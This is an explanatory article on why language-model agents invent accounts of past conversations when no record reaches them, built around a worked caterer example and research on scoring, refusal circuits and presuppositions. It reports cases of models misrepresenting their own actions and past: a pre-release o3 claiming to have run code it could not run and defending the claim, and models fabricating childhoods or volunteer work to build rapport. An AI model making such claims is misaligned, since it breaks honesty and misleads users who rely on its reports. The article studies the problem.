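# Recall and Invention in Language-Model Agents: What They Say About Past Events With and Without Stored Memory

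## What an agent can know of its past, and what counts as inventing it

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one small chunk (a token) at a time. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it hold conversations, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. People often ask agents about earlier exchanges, with questions such as "Which option did we settle on?", "What did I tell you about the budget?" and "Why did you change that file?" If the software has kept a record and shows it to the model, the agent can answer from that record. Otherwise, the agent can say that it has no record to answer from, or it can produce a fluent, specific account of something that never happened. Users often can't tell an invented account from a real one by reading it.

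### Why nothing carries over between sessions

The absence of memory follows from how software calls a model. A program sends the model some text, the model computes a reply, and the model itself does not change. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the company's interface as "stateless" by default, which means the developer has to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". Even within a single session, meaning one continuous exchange with an agent, the model rereads the whole conversation each time it replies, because it does not remember even the user's last message.

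Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets a developer continue from an earlier one by giving its identifier. Anthropic is testing threads that expire five minutes after the last request. This is more convenient for the developer, but the old text still goes into the model, and OpenAI still bills for it as input.

Anthropic's guide also mentions that the developer, rather than its model, Claude, can write the earlier "assistant" messages in a request. A model that reads a transcript in which it recommended a restaurant has no other record to check it against.

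A model can answer questions about the past only from its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold general knowledge, such as what caterers do, what customers tend to ask them, and how a planning conversation usually goes. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a teaching page, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on. Its size is limited. For one 2024 version of GPT-4o, an older model, OpenAI gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for input and output together. If a private conversation from March is in neither the weights nor the context window, the model has no information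 about it.

Weights do change when a company retrains a model, and a later model could learn something from old conversations if the company trained on them (OpenAI does not train on data from its developer interface without explicit consent). Researchers are also looking for ways to let models keep learning. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents one, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts memory held in the weights as one form of agent memory. But the same survey describes ordinary language models as static, because nobody can update their parameters quickly. An agent normally starts a new session with the weights it had in the last one.

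### How the past gets back in front of the model

To use information from an earlier session, an agent needs a memory store, which is a record kept outside the model as transcripts, extracted facts or summaries. Software chooses what to keep from each session, stores it as entries, and may later merge, correct or delete some of them. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the entries that seem most relevant and inserts them into the context window, and the model answers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a post for a law firm's blog, says that an AI system that remembers you "is simply designed to read selected notes".

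Hu and colleagues write these steps as functions. Let $\mathcal{M}_t$ be the store at time $t$, and let $\phi_t$ be whatever the agent has just produced or received, such as a tool's output. A formation function $F$ picks out what to keep, and an evolution function $E$ fits it into the existing store. A retrieval function $R$ takes the store, the current observation $o_t$ (here, the user's message) and the task $Q$, and returns a selection $m_t$. The agent's policy $\pi$ then turns all of this into an action $a_t$, which may be a reply:

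$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = E(F(\mathcal{M}_t, \phi_t)), \qquad m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

Without retrieval, $m_t$ is a null input, but $\pi$ still returns an action. The agent can therefore describe March even though the store has supplied no information about it. Any restraint has to come from the model's training or instructions, or from checks in the surrounding software.

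### Mara's caterer

For example, a user named Mara is organising an event. On 12 March she and her agent compare caterers and choose Alder Kitchen, and Mara mentions that one guest has a nut allergy. In June she opens a new session and asks which caterer they chose in March and what she said about the guests. This is a presupposing question because she takes for granted that the March conversation happened.

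What the reply amounts to depends on where the record of 12 March is at the moment the model answers.

| Where the record is | Right caterer, right allergy | Invented answer | Abstention | "I have no memory of that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: no software saved it | True by luck; still fabricated recall if the agent presents it as memory | Fabricated recall | The right response | True, so not a false denial |
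| In the store, but retrieval missed it | True by luck, as above | Fabricated recall, following a retrieval failure | The right response to what the model can read, though the store holds the answer | True of the context window, though the store holds the record |
| In the context window | Recall from the record | Embellishment if it adds to the record; "retrieved but unused" if it replaces the recorded fact | Retrieved but unused | False denial |

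Abstention means saying that the available record does not answer the question. In a false denial, the agent says it has no memory of an event whose record is in the context window. A fact is "retrieved but unused" when it is in the context window but the agent's answer or action does not reflect it.

When no record reaches the model, it reads the same text whether the record was never saved or the search missed it, and Mara loses the same information. The difference matters to the person who maintains the system, because an unsaved record calls for better writing to memory and a missed one calls for better retrieval. In either case, the agent can truthfully say "I can't find anything about a caterer." It would be false to say "You never told me about a caterer," because she did.

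The example includes an allergy because some errors are harder to catch than others. Mara will probably notice if the agent names the wrong caterer, since she will ring them, but if it tells her that nobody on the guest list had any dietary needs, she may well miss the error.

### The definition

Fabricated recall is a specific statement about a past event, offered as memory, that rests on no record available to the agent.

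A remark such as "we may have talked about food" is not "specific". A statement can be "offered as memory" without the word "remember". An agent that answers a question about March with "We went with Alder Kitchen" is reporting what happened. Information is "available" if it is in the context window when the model writes its answer. This excludes an entry that retrieval missed and a file that the agent could have opened but didn't.

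"Rests on" is harder to pin down, and the philosophy of memory is useful here. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that the difference between remembering something and inventing it lies in the causal history of the thought. A person remembers a thing only if, had they not taken it in at the time, they would not be bringing it to mind now. For an agent the equivalent test concerns the record. Suppose the March transcript had shown Mara choosing some other caterer. If the June answer would have changed to match, it rests on the record. If the agent would have answered "Alder Kitchen" regardless, it does not. With people this is mostly a thought experiment, but with an agent somebody can run it: edit the transcript, send the request again and compare the answers. (It takes more than one run, since a model can answer the same request differently each time.)

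One of Bernecker's examples shows why the presence of a record is not enough for remembering. Jane is severely depressed, and whenever someone is friendly to her, she later recalls the encounter as unfriendly. Then she meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later she correctly recalls that Jennifer disliked her. The meeting helped produce that thought, but Jane would have recalled dislike however Jennifer had behaved, so Bernecker denies that she remembers it. An agent could go wrong in the same way by reporting "no allergies" for every guest list in its context window, even though it would be right about most of the lists without reading any.

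### Hallucination, embellishment, role-play and lying

Hallucination is the general term for output that is false or unsupported. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use a common division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. An invented caterer fits neither category very well, because Mara's choice is a fact that no reference work contains, and in June she has supplied nothing for the agent to distort.

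The survey also includes a class of "memorization hallucinations", in which an agent trusts its stored memory without checking it and acts on outdated, fabricated or conflated entries. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes "memory confabulation", in which an agent writes a mistaken account of its own failure into memory and keeps acting on it in later attempts. Both require a faulty stored record, whereas an agent that fabricates recall has no record of the event.

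Embellishment is invented detail that an agent adds to a recorded event. If the transcript shows the choice of Alder Kitchen and the agent adds that Mara loved the mushroom tart at the tasting, the detail about the tart is embellishment. If the record contains a person's name but not the event, the agent has fabricated the event. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports an audit of a book of first-person anecdotes about Renze's own life, which language models had drafted without access to the documents about that life. One of the audit's four verdicts, "real setting/person, invented specific scene", covers scenes that contain true things but describe a made-up event. Similarly, if Mara's June session contains only a profile note that she is organising an event, and the agent describes a telephone call in March about menus, it has fabricated the call.

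Renze calls a scene "fabricated" only when the documents contradict it, because a scene with no support in the documents may still have happened. That is sensible for an auditor who has only the finished text and the documents. Someone who can inspect the context window can check what a statement was based on without needing to know whether it was true.

An agent that talks about a character's past in role-play is not fabricating recall, provided the user knows that it is playing a character. *MemoryForge* (2026) describes a system that writes artificial life histories for characters. Given the description "a 35-year-old scientist in New York", the system produced Elena R., a biotech researcher born in 1991, with summaries of eight periods of her life, eighteen general memories and three detailed experiences. An agent that plays Elena has this fictional record to work from when it talks about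 her student days.

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) describes a behaviour it calls self-confabulation. In conversations that invited the model to share something in return, it made up pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup, which deepened the rapport with the user. A language model has no childhood, so these are pure cases of fabricated recall. A single instruction removed the behaviour.

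Chen treats self-confabulation as a failure of honesty in its own right, a kind of deception. Lying also requires an intention to deceive, and whether language models have such intentions is disputed. The definition of fabricated recall does not depend on whether they do. It includes cases where someone did intend to deceive, such as when a company instructs its agent to tell every returning customer that it remembers them, and the agent invents a detail.

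### How far the comparison with human confabulation goes

The nearest human counterpart is confabulation, a symptom of some memory disorders. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines it as producing false memories without intending to deceive, and notes that patients feel strongly that they are right. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after damage to the front of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry sincerely fills a gap in his memory with something plausible given what he still knows, and does so again when his answer is challenged. Some patients invent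 whole events. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who claims to have spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital.

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term "confabulation" to Korsakoff's work on amnesic patients and reports that in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that makes up for missing memory. Kopelman later introduced the terms now in use, spontaneous and provoked confabulation. According to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, patients produce provoked confabulations in response to direct questions.

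The comparison with agents holds up best here. Mara's question in June is a provocation in the clinical sense, a direct question about an event, put to something that may have no reliable information about it. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) drew the same parallel for prompts that refer the model to a section that does not exist. Henry's answers and an invented caterer are also both plausible. As Henry's adopted children show, anyone who presses an agent for details may get more that fit the first answer, but these are not evidence that a record exists.

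The comparison fails because Henry's errors distort a life that he lived. He did marry, and the children are real. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes patients filling gaps with content from real memories displaced in time. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* summarises Kopelman's view that provoked confabulation extends normal memory processes to a "weak" memory trace. An agent without a record has neither a weak nor a displaced trace of 12 March. It has only general knowledge of how people other than Mara talk about caterers.

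The agent's invention also differs from a patient's in that no injury causes it. A model that starts a session without memory of the last one is working as its makers built it. Confident wording in its answer does not establish that the model has anything like a patient's feeling of being right. The missing information is also often easy to supply. Nobody can restore Henry's memory of his 30 years of marriage, but if a transcript from March exists, software can include all of it in the model's input.

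Whether an agent that reads such a transcript "remembers" March depends partly on what counts as part of the agent. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) discusses people who have forgotten an event, read about it in their diary and take themselves to be remembering it, which philosophers call relearning. If the agent is only the model, everything it reports from a memory store is relearned, but if the store is part of the agent, its answers look more like memory. Mara can ignore this question as long as the answer depends on the record. She is affected by Michaelian's other point, that a diary can be wrong and a person who relearns from it faithfully will acquire a falsehood. Likewise, an agent that repeats a false entry has not invented anything, because the error is in the entry.

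### Three hard cases

Suppose that no record reaches the model, but the agent says, as if recalling it, that they chose Alder Kitchen, and happens to be right. Under the definition this is still fabricated recall, although people usually reserve such words for falsehoods. Bernecker and Michaelian both accept this result for humans. Bernecker cites an imagined patient who cannot access any information about his own life and gives his correct age by chance, and Michaelian calls such cases veridical confabulation. For agents there is also a practical reason to accept it. The process that produced the right name this time will produce wrong ones at other times, and a test that scores only correctness will miss the problem, especially with yes-or-no questions. If the agent had asked "Was it Alder Kitchen, by any chance?", it would only have made a lucky guess, because it would not have presented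 the name as a memory.

A true detail that the agent infers from general knowledge is more contentious. With no record in view, the agent tells Mara: "You said you wanted to keep the cost down." She did say that, as nearly everyone does. Michaelian argues that remembering doesn't require information retained from the event, as long as a reliable process within the person produces an accurate result. Someone applying this theory to agents might say that a guess that is right nine times in ten is not far from memory. Bernecker objects that without a causal link to the past event, nothing explains why the results match it. The agent's guesses match because most customers are alike, but that is a poor explanation for Mara's purposes. She wants to know what she said, and the inference fails exactly where she differs from other customers. "You didn't mention any allergies" might be right for most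 people planning an event but would be wrong about the one guest who matters. Bernecker's test therefore fits better, and the remark about cost counts as fabricated recall because the agent would have made it even if Mara had said that cost didn't matter. "People usually set a budget at this stage, so you probably did too" would have been fine, because it presents the inference as an inference.

In the last case the March transcript is in the context window and the agent replies, "I have no memory of that." This is a false denial rather than fabricated recall, since the reply describes no past event. One could defend the sentence as literally true, because the weights hold nothing about March and the model is only reading a transcript. That defence works if the agent goes on to report what the transcript shows. "I don't carry memories between sessions, but the record from 12 March shows that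 you chose Alder Kitchen" is accurate and gives Mara what she needs. If the reply stops after the denial, Mara will conclude that the information is gone when it is in the text the model has just read. A stronger denial can itself be fabricated recall. If an agent with no record tells her "We never discussed a caterer," it is making a specific claim about the past without evidence, just as it would be if it made up a caterer's name.

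## Why a model invents a past it has no record of

When Mara asks in June which caterer they chose and no record reaches the model, it could easily say that it has no record, but it may name a caterer anyway. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, involving how developers train and score models, how models work internally, and how the question is worded. More than one may apply at once. Almost all of the evidence comes from questions about the world, such as birthdays and film awards, so applying it to a private conversation requires a further inference.

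### People who write about the past usually remember it

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust its weights so that it assigns high probability to the text that comes next in an enormous collection of human writing. During post-training, they turn the model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others.

In human writing, a person who answers a question like Mara's, "Which caterer did we go with?", was usually there. They give a name and perhaps a detail about the food. People who have nothing to recall rarely say so in writing. A specific recollection is therefore a likely continuation of the question, and a model can learn what recollections look like without having a record of the event it is asked about.

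Anthropic's researchers saw a completion of this kind when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting. The model had no information about anyone of that name, but it continued with "Pickleball" because the sentence needed a sport. When the researchers asked the same model in chat format what sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

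Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect such errors after pretraining. They compare writing true statements with the easier job of telling true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and sort them by whether the model assigns each one a high or a low probability. If this sorting goes badly, the model must also produce errors when it writes:

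$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the sorting misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is small too. If nothing in the data indicates the right date, sorting does little better than chance, so err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half and the bound on err is close to 1.

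Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Mara's choice of caterer is just as arbitrary, and it does not appear in the training data at all.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would poorly imitate text in which people mostly answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the result to pretrained models. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know".

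The closest evidence about a model's account of its own past comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got there, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn the arithmetic itself without such hints. This is a hypothesis, and it concerns a sum done only a moment earlier, but the pattern is the same as when a model invents a caterer. In both cases it gives the account that a person in its position would give.

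None of this explains why models still make things up after post-training. Claude's two answers about Batkin show that post-training can teach a model to say it doesn't know instead of making up a sport.

### Right-or-wrong scoring pays for guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models for hallucinations. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses will rank higher, so developers who want a good ranking will tend to end up with a model that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its marking guide such a reply might still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

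The argument is easy to work through with numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that a guess is right, and let $\lambda$ be the number of points that an error costs. "I don't know" earns 0, and a guess earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

Suppose Mara's agent has no record but could guess the right caterer 5% of the time, because the town has a limited number of caterers. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the error penalty $\lambda$ is 0, so a guess scores 0.05 on average, slightly more than the 0 for abstaining. If an error loses 3 points, a guess scores $0.05 - 3 \times 0.95 = -2.80$ on average, and abstaining is much better. Guessing scores better than abstaining only if $p$, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

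| Points lost for an error | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above | Average score for naming a caterer at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, such as 75%, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring rule, since one more specialised test of hallucination would not change which models rank highest.

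The argument also applies to agents with memory stores. Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucination, but that grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer. Mara's agent is in that position when its memory system finds nothing about March.

A penalty of 3 points per error would stop the agent from naming a caterer but not from denying that Mara mentioned an allergy, which is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose that nine in ten people who plan an event never mention an allergy. An agent with no record that tells her "You didn't mention any allergies" then has a 90% chance of being right. It scores $0.9 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.60$ on average, and the penalty has to exceed 9 points before abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but they consider that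 impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

Kalai and colleagues have shown which behaviour scores best, but not how much of any given model's invention comes from optimising for scores. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) offers only indirect evidence on that question. In its experiment, researchers told models that they would lose points for errors, then increased the penalty. The models kept answering, and their average scores fell below zero. Adding a sentence that told them to use their own confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. In a similar but much smaller test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

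If guessing is a habit from training, changing the rewards in training should reduce it more than announcing a penalty afterwards. Several groups now do this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which gives one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The paper's own method trains for explicit confidence targets while largely preserving the model's general abilities. This supports the view that rewards shape guessing, but it does not show that benchmark scores caused the guessing, because a model that had picked up the habit from human writing would also respond to the new rewards.

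### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

Anthropic's researchers also studied what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline a question. They traced how its "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or weaken one another. They found that the model declines by default, because a circuit that is normally on leads it to reply that it has too little information. When the question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature becomes active and suppresses that circuit, so the model answers. The name Michael Batkin does not activate this feature, so the model declines.

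To check that these features drive the behaviour, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Claude then replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

The circuit sometimes misfires without any interference. Anthropic describes cases where the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Recognising the name suppresses the refusal, so the model gives an answer anyway. The researchers traced one such error, in which Claude credited a well-known AI researcher with a famous paper by other people. Asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper.

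These experiments all tested facts about the world, not past sessions. With Mara's question, the effect might depend on the wording. "Which caterer did we choose?" contains no name, so the model might still refuse by default. "Did we go with Alder Kitchen?" does contain one, and if Alder Kitchen were a famous restaurant, the name might suppress the refusal. Familiarity is a rough guide to whether a model can answer questions about a public figure, but a caterer's fame has no bearing on whether Mara discussed it with her agent on 12 March.

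Not all models refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and got 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. Every refusal was on a question about events after the model's training data ended. On obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, the model always answered and was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Kazei found an internal feature associated with refusing but no comparable one for making things up. This model answers by default, and a recent date seems to be what makes it refuse. Mara's question mentions March but no year, so it may lack that cue.

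Llama 3.2 3B, a model of roughly similar size, refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, which puts it closer to Claude. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default, and notes that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been getting confidently wrong. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The comparison covers only a few small models that differ in other ways, so it is suggestive at best.

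Kazei also tried to turn wrong answers into refusals by shifting Qwen's internal state just before its first word. With a large enough shift, nearly all of the answers opened the way the model's refusals usually do ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."), but only about 30% ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. An agent could likewise tell Mara that it doesn't remember past sessions and then name a caterer.

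Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied larger open models and used some questions that are closer to a missing memory. One of their three test sets pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer, and another removes a document that the answer depends on. For each question $x$, they took the model's scores for every possible first word and subtracted the best score for a word that begins an abstention from the best score for any other word:

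$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*(x)}(x) - z_{a^*(x)}(x)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Across ten models, $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher $\Delta$ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore carried information about which questions they could not answer, but $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and Nguyen and colleagues traced these positive values to the order in which parts of the model act. The parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while the parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the later parts cut wrongful answers from 29.6%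 to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

On this evidence, a model that invents a caterer may have had an internal sign that the record was missing, but the sign was lost before it could affect the answer. A small classifier that directly read the relevant parts of the models chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, which suggests that software around an agent could use that information even when the agent fails to.

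### Questions that take the past for granted

When a question presupposes something, a cooperative listener normally accepts the premise and answers. If a model with no record accepts the premise of Mara's question, its answer needs a name, and the model can produce many that would fit.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how readily models go along with false claims. They wrote five queries for each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. They focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11%, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. When the wording was most insistent,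 they failed to challenge 37 to 70%. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read through 240 failures and found that in 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning and then agreed with the user anyway. In about 12%, the model invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for a piece of writing that backed the claim. The researchers think models probably treat agreement as what the user wants, but they did not test that explanation.

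Mara's case differs from these because her premise, that she chose a caterer in March, is true. Her agent would be right to accept it, and goes wrong only when it invents the caterer's name. The agent also can't check her premise against general knowledge, as a model could with a claim about vaccines. The effect of wording still carries over. If stronger presuppositions produce more agreement, "Remind me why we were so sure about the caterer" should lead to more invention than "Do you have any record of a caterer?"

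Telling the model to be suspicious of premises is a poor remedy. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small and medium-sized models on 1,000 questions that people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for identifying which questions had false premises. When asked directly to rate the soundness of the premises, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and the false ones 0.84. A model instructed to check premises challenged true and false ones alike because it could not distinguish them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off in a wider range of models and methods. The methods that did better on false premises tended to do worse on ordinary questions because they also rejected true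 premises.

An over-suspicious agent would be no better for Mara, since flatly denying that they ever discussed a caterer would also be fabricated recall. Wagner got better results by asking the model to challenge a premise only when a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, flagged it. This tripled the precision of the challenges. But the probes separated sound from false premises only moderately well, and they were used to detect mistakes about the world, which Mara had not made.

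### When the agent can't read its own reasoning

An agent can lose the record of its own reasoning within a single session. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, and some systems delete that working from the context window before the user's next message. If the user then asks "How did you check that?", they are asking about text the model can no longer read. The model can still see its earlier answer, so its account has to fit that answer.

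Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In its April 2025 report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, the lab found that the model frequently claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, and defended the claims in detail when users questioned them. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model had no tool for running code, but it said it had generated and tested the number with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model said it had made a mistake copying it. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Such false claims were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its ordinary GPT models.

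Transluce's explanations for these observations were hypotheses, which its researchers could not test because they lacked the necessary access to OpenAI's training. Some were general, such as the tendency of pretrained models to hallucinate and of post-trained models to please the user. Others would apply especially to reasoning models. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it couldn't do something. A model that had code tools during training may go on describing their use when it no longer has them. And because the software removes earlier reasoning, a model asked about that reasoning has no record of it and may make up a plausible account.

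Missing reasoning can't explain everything in these conversations. When o3 first told the user that it had tested the number, it still had access to the reasoning for that reply. Deleting that reasoning could explain only o3's later answers, when the user asked how the test had worked. Repeating the conversations with the earlier reasoning left in would show whether the invented details disappear.

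Storing a model's written reasoning might not entirely prevent invented accounts, because that reasoning can be inaccurate. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to it. An agent that later reread those steps and reported them accurately would still be describing a calculation that never happened.

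### What the causes predict for Mara

Suppose the model is given no record of March, and Mara asks which caterer they chose. The proposed causes would not all produce the same reply.

| Cause | Predicted reply | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text by people who remember | Invention: a plausible caterer | Post-training that teaches the model to admit it has no record |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | Invention, even with a 5% chance of being right | Training that makes errors cost points |
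| Default refusal, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Abstention | A familiar name in the question, which could tip it into invention |
| Default answering, as in Qwen3-1.7B | Invention | A cue that the model links with refusing, such as a recent date |
| A presupposing question | Invention, and more of it as the wording gets stronger | A neutral question about whether a record exists |
| Removed reasoning | No prediction about the choice itself; invention if she asks how the agent reached an earlier recommendation | Leaving the reasoning in the context window |

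Only the default refusal clearly favours abstention, and whether an agent has one depends on its underlying model. Two agents with the same empty memory store could therefore give opposite answers to Mara's question. The only thing in the table that Mara controls is her wording. She could ask, "Do you have a record of which caterer we chose in March?" This still presupposes that a caterer was chosen, but "no" is a complete and natural answer to it.

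## What agents say when no record exists

Researchers who tested what models say about a past they have no record of found rates of invention ranging from almost none to nearly total. The results vary partly because the researchers counted different things, such as scenes in a diary, turns in a conversation or scores from a judge. Much of the remaining variation comes from what they asked the models to do.

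### A diary written without the diarist's records

The most lopsided result comes from Renze's audit of a book about her own life. The book has 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year, each centred on an anecdote with a lesson. OpenAI models wrote entries in July and August 2025, as did a coding tool whose underlying model nobody recorded. The request for each entry included a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. It did not include Renze's memoirs, articles or talks, though she can't rule out that the chat sessions contained other details about her.

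In July 2026, Claude-based agents compared the central scene of every entry with two memoirs, about 353,000 words of Renze's published writing and talks, and several smaller records. They gave each scene one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The setting or person is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
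| Unverified | Nothing in the records anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The entry asserts something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

In total, 354 entries (96.7%) failed verification, but the records contradict only 19 of them. Those 19 include a trip to Disney World "with the kids" (Renze has no children), preparations to sail to New Zealand, and a first keynote speech in Antarctica.

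Some false details came up repeatedly. A keyword search linked five entries to the nonexistent children and another five to a car accident in adulthood. Renze did have a serious car accident, but in her teens. These counts are upper limits, because an entry can match a keyword without making the false claim. Still, a reader of the book would come across the children more than once and might take the second mention as confirmation of the first, though both are false.

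One model audited the other models' work, and Renze personally ruled on only four points. To test the labels, she had two more models rate a random sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original auditor on whether a scene was verified for 57 and 59 of the 60, though high agreement is easy to reach when almost nothing is verified. They agreed on which of the four verdicts applied for only 63% and 82% of entries, and most of the disputes were over whether an entry was "weak" or "unverified". For example, one entry has Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company. She did work there, but no record mentions the hours. The original auditor called this unverified, and both later raters called it weak. These disputes make the 62% in the table uncertain, but they don't undermine the finding that very few scenes had any support.

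The models that wrote the book are now old, so in August 2026 Renze gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same inputs for 60 of the days. A rater that did not know which model wrote each entry found no verified scene in either set. With 60 entries per model, this is consistent with a true failure rate of 94% to 100%. The rater saw only excerpts that a keyword search picked from the records, so it may have missed support for a few scenes, but the newer models clearly did no better than the old ones.

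Renze's figures describe what happens when a task can hardly be completed without invention. The models were asked for a personal anecdote and given almost nothing to base it on. A human ghostwriter with the same brief could call the client instead of making something up, but the models could not. Mainly for this reason, and also because the audit covers only one person's life, the figures are not a reliable guide to the chance that an agent will invent something when Mara asks about her caterer.

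### Swapping stories

Users can also ask for a memory much less directly. Chen studied conversations in which a user describes an experience and asks the model to respond in kind. The model Chen tested, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, made up a past for itself on about 40% of turns. In one example, it wrote, "I used to volunteer on a youth crisis line, so I get it." Invented memories like this are easier to count than those in a diary audit, because a language model can't have volunteered on a crisis line and the claim doesn't have to be checked against an archive.

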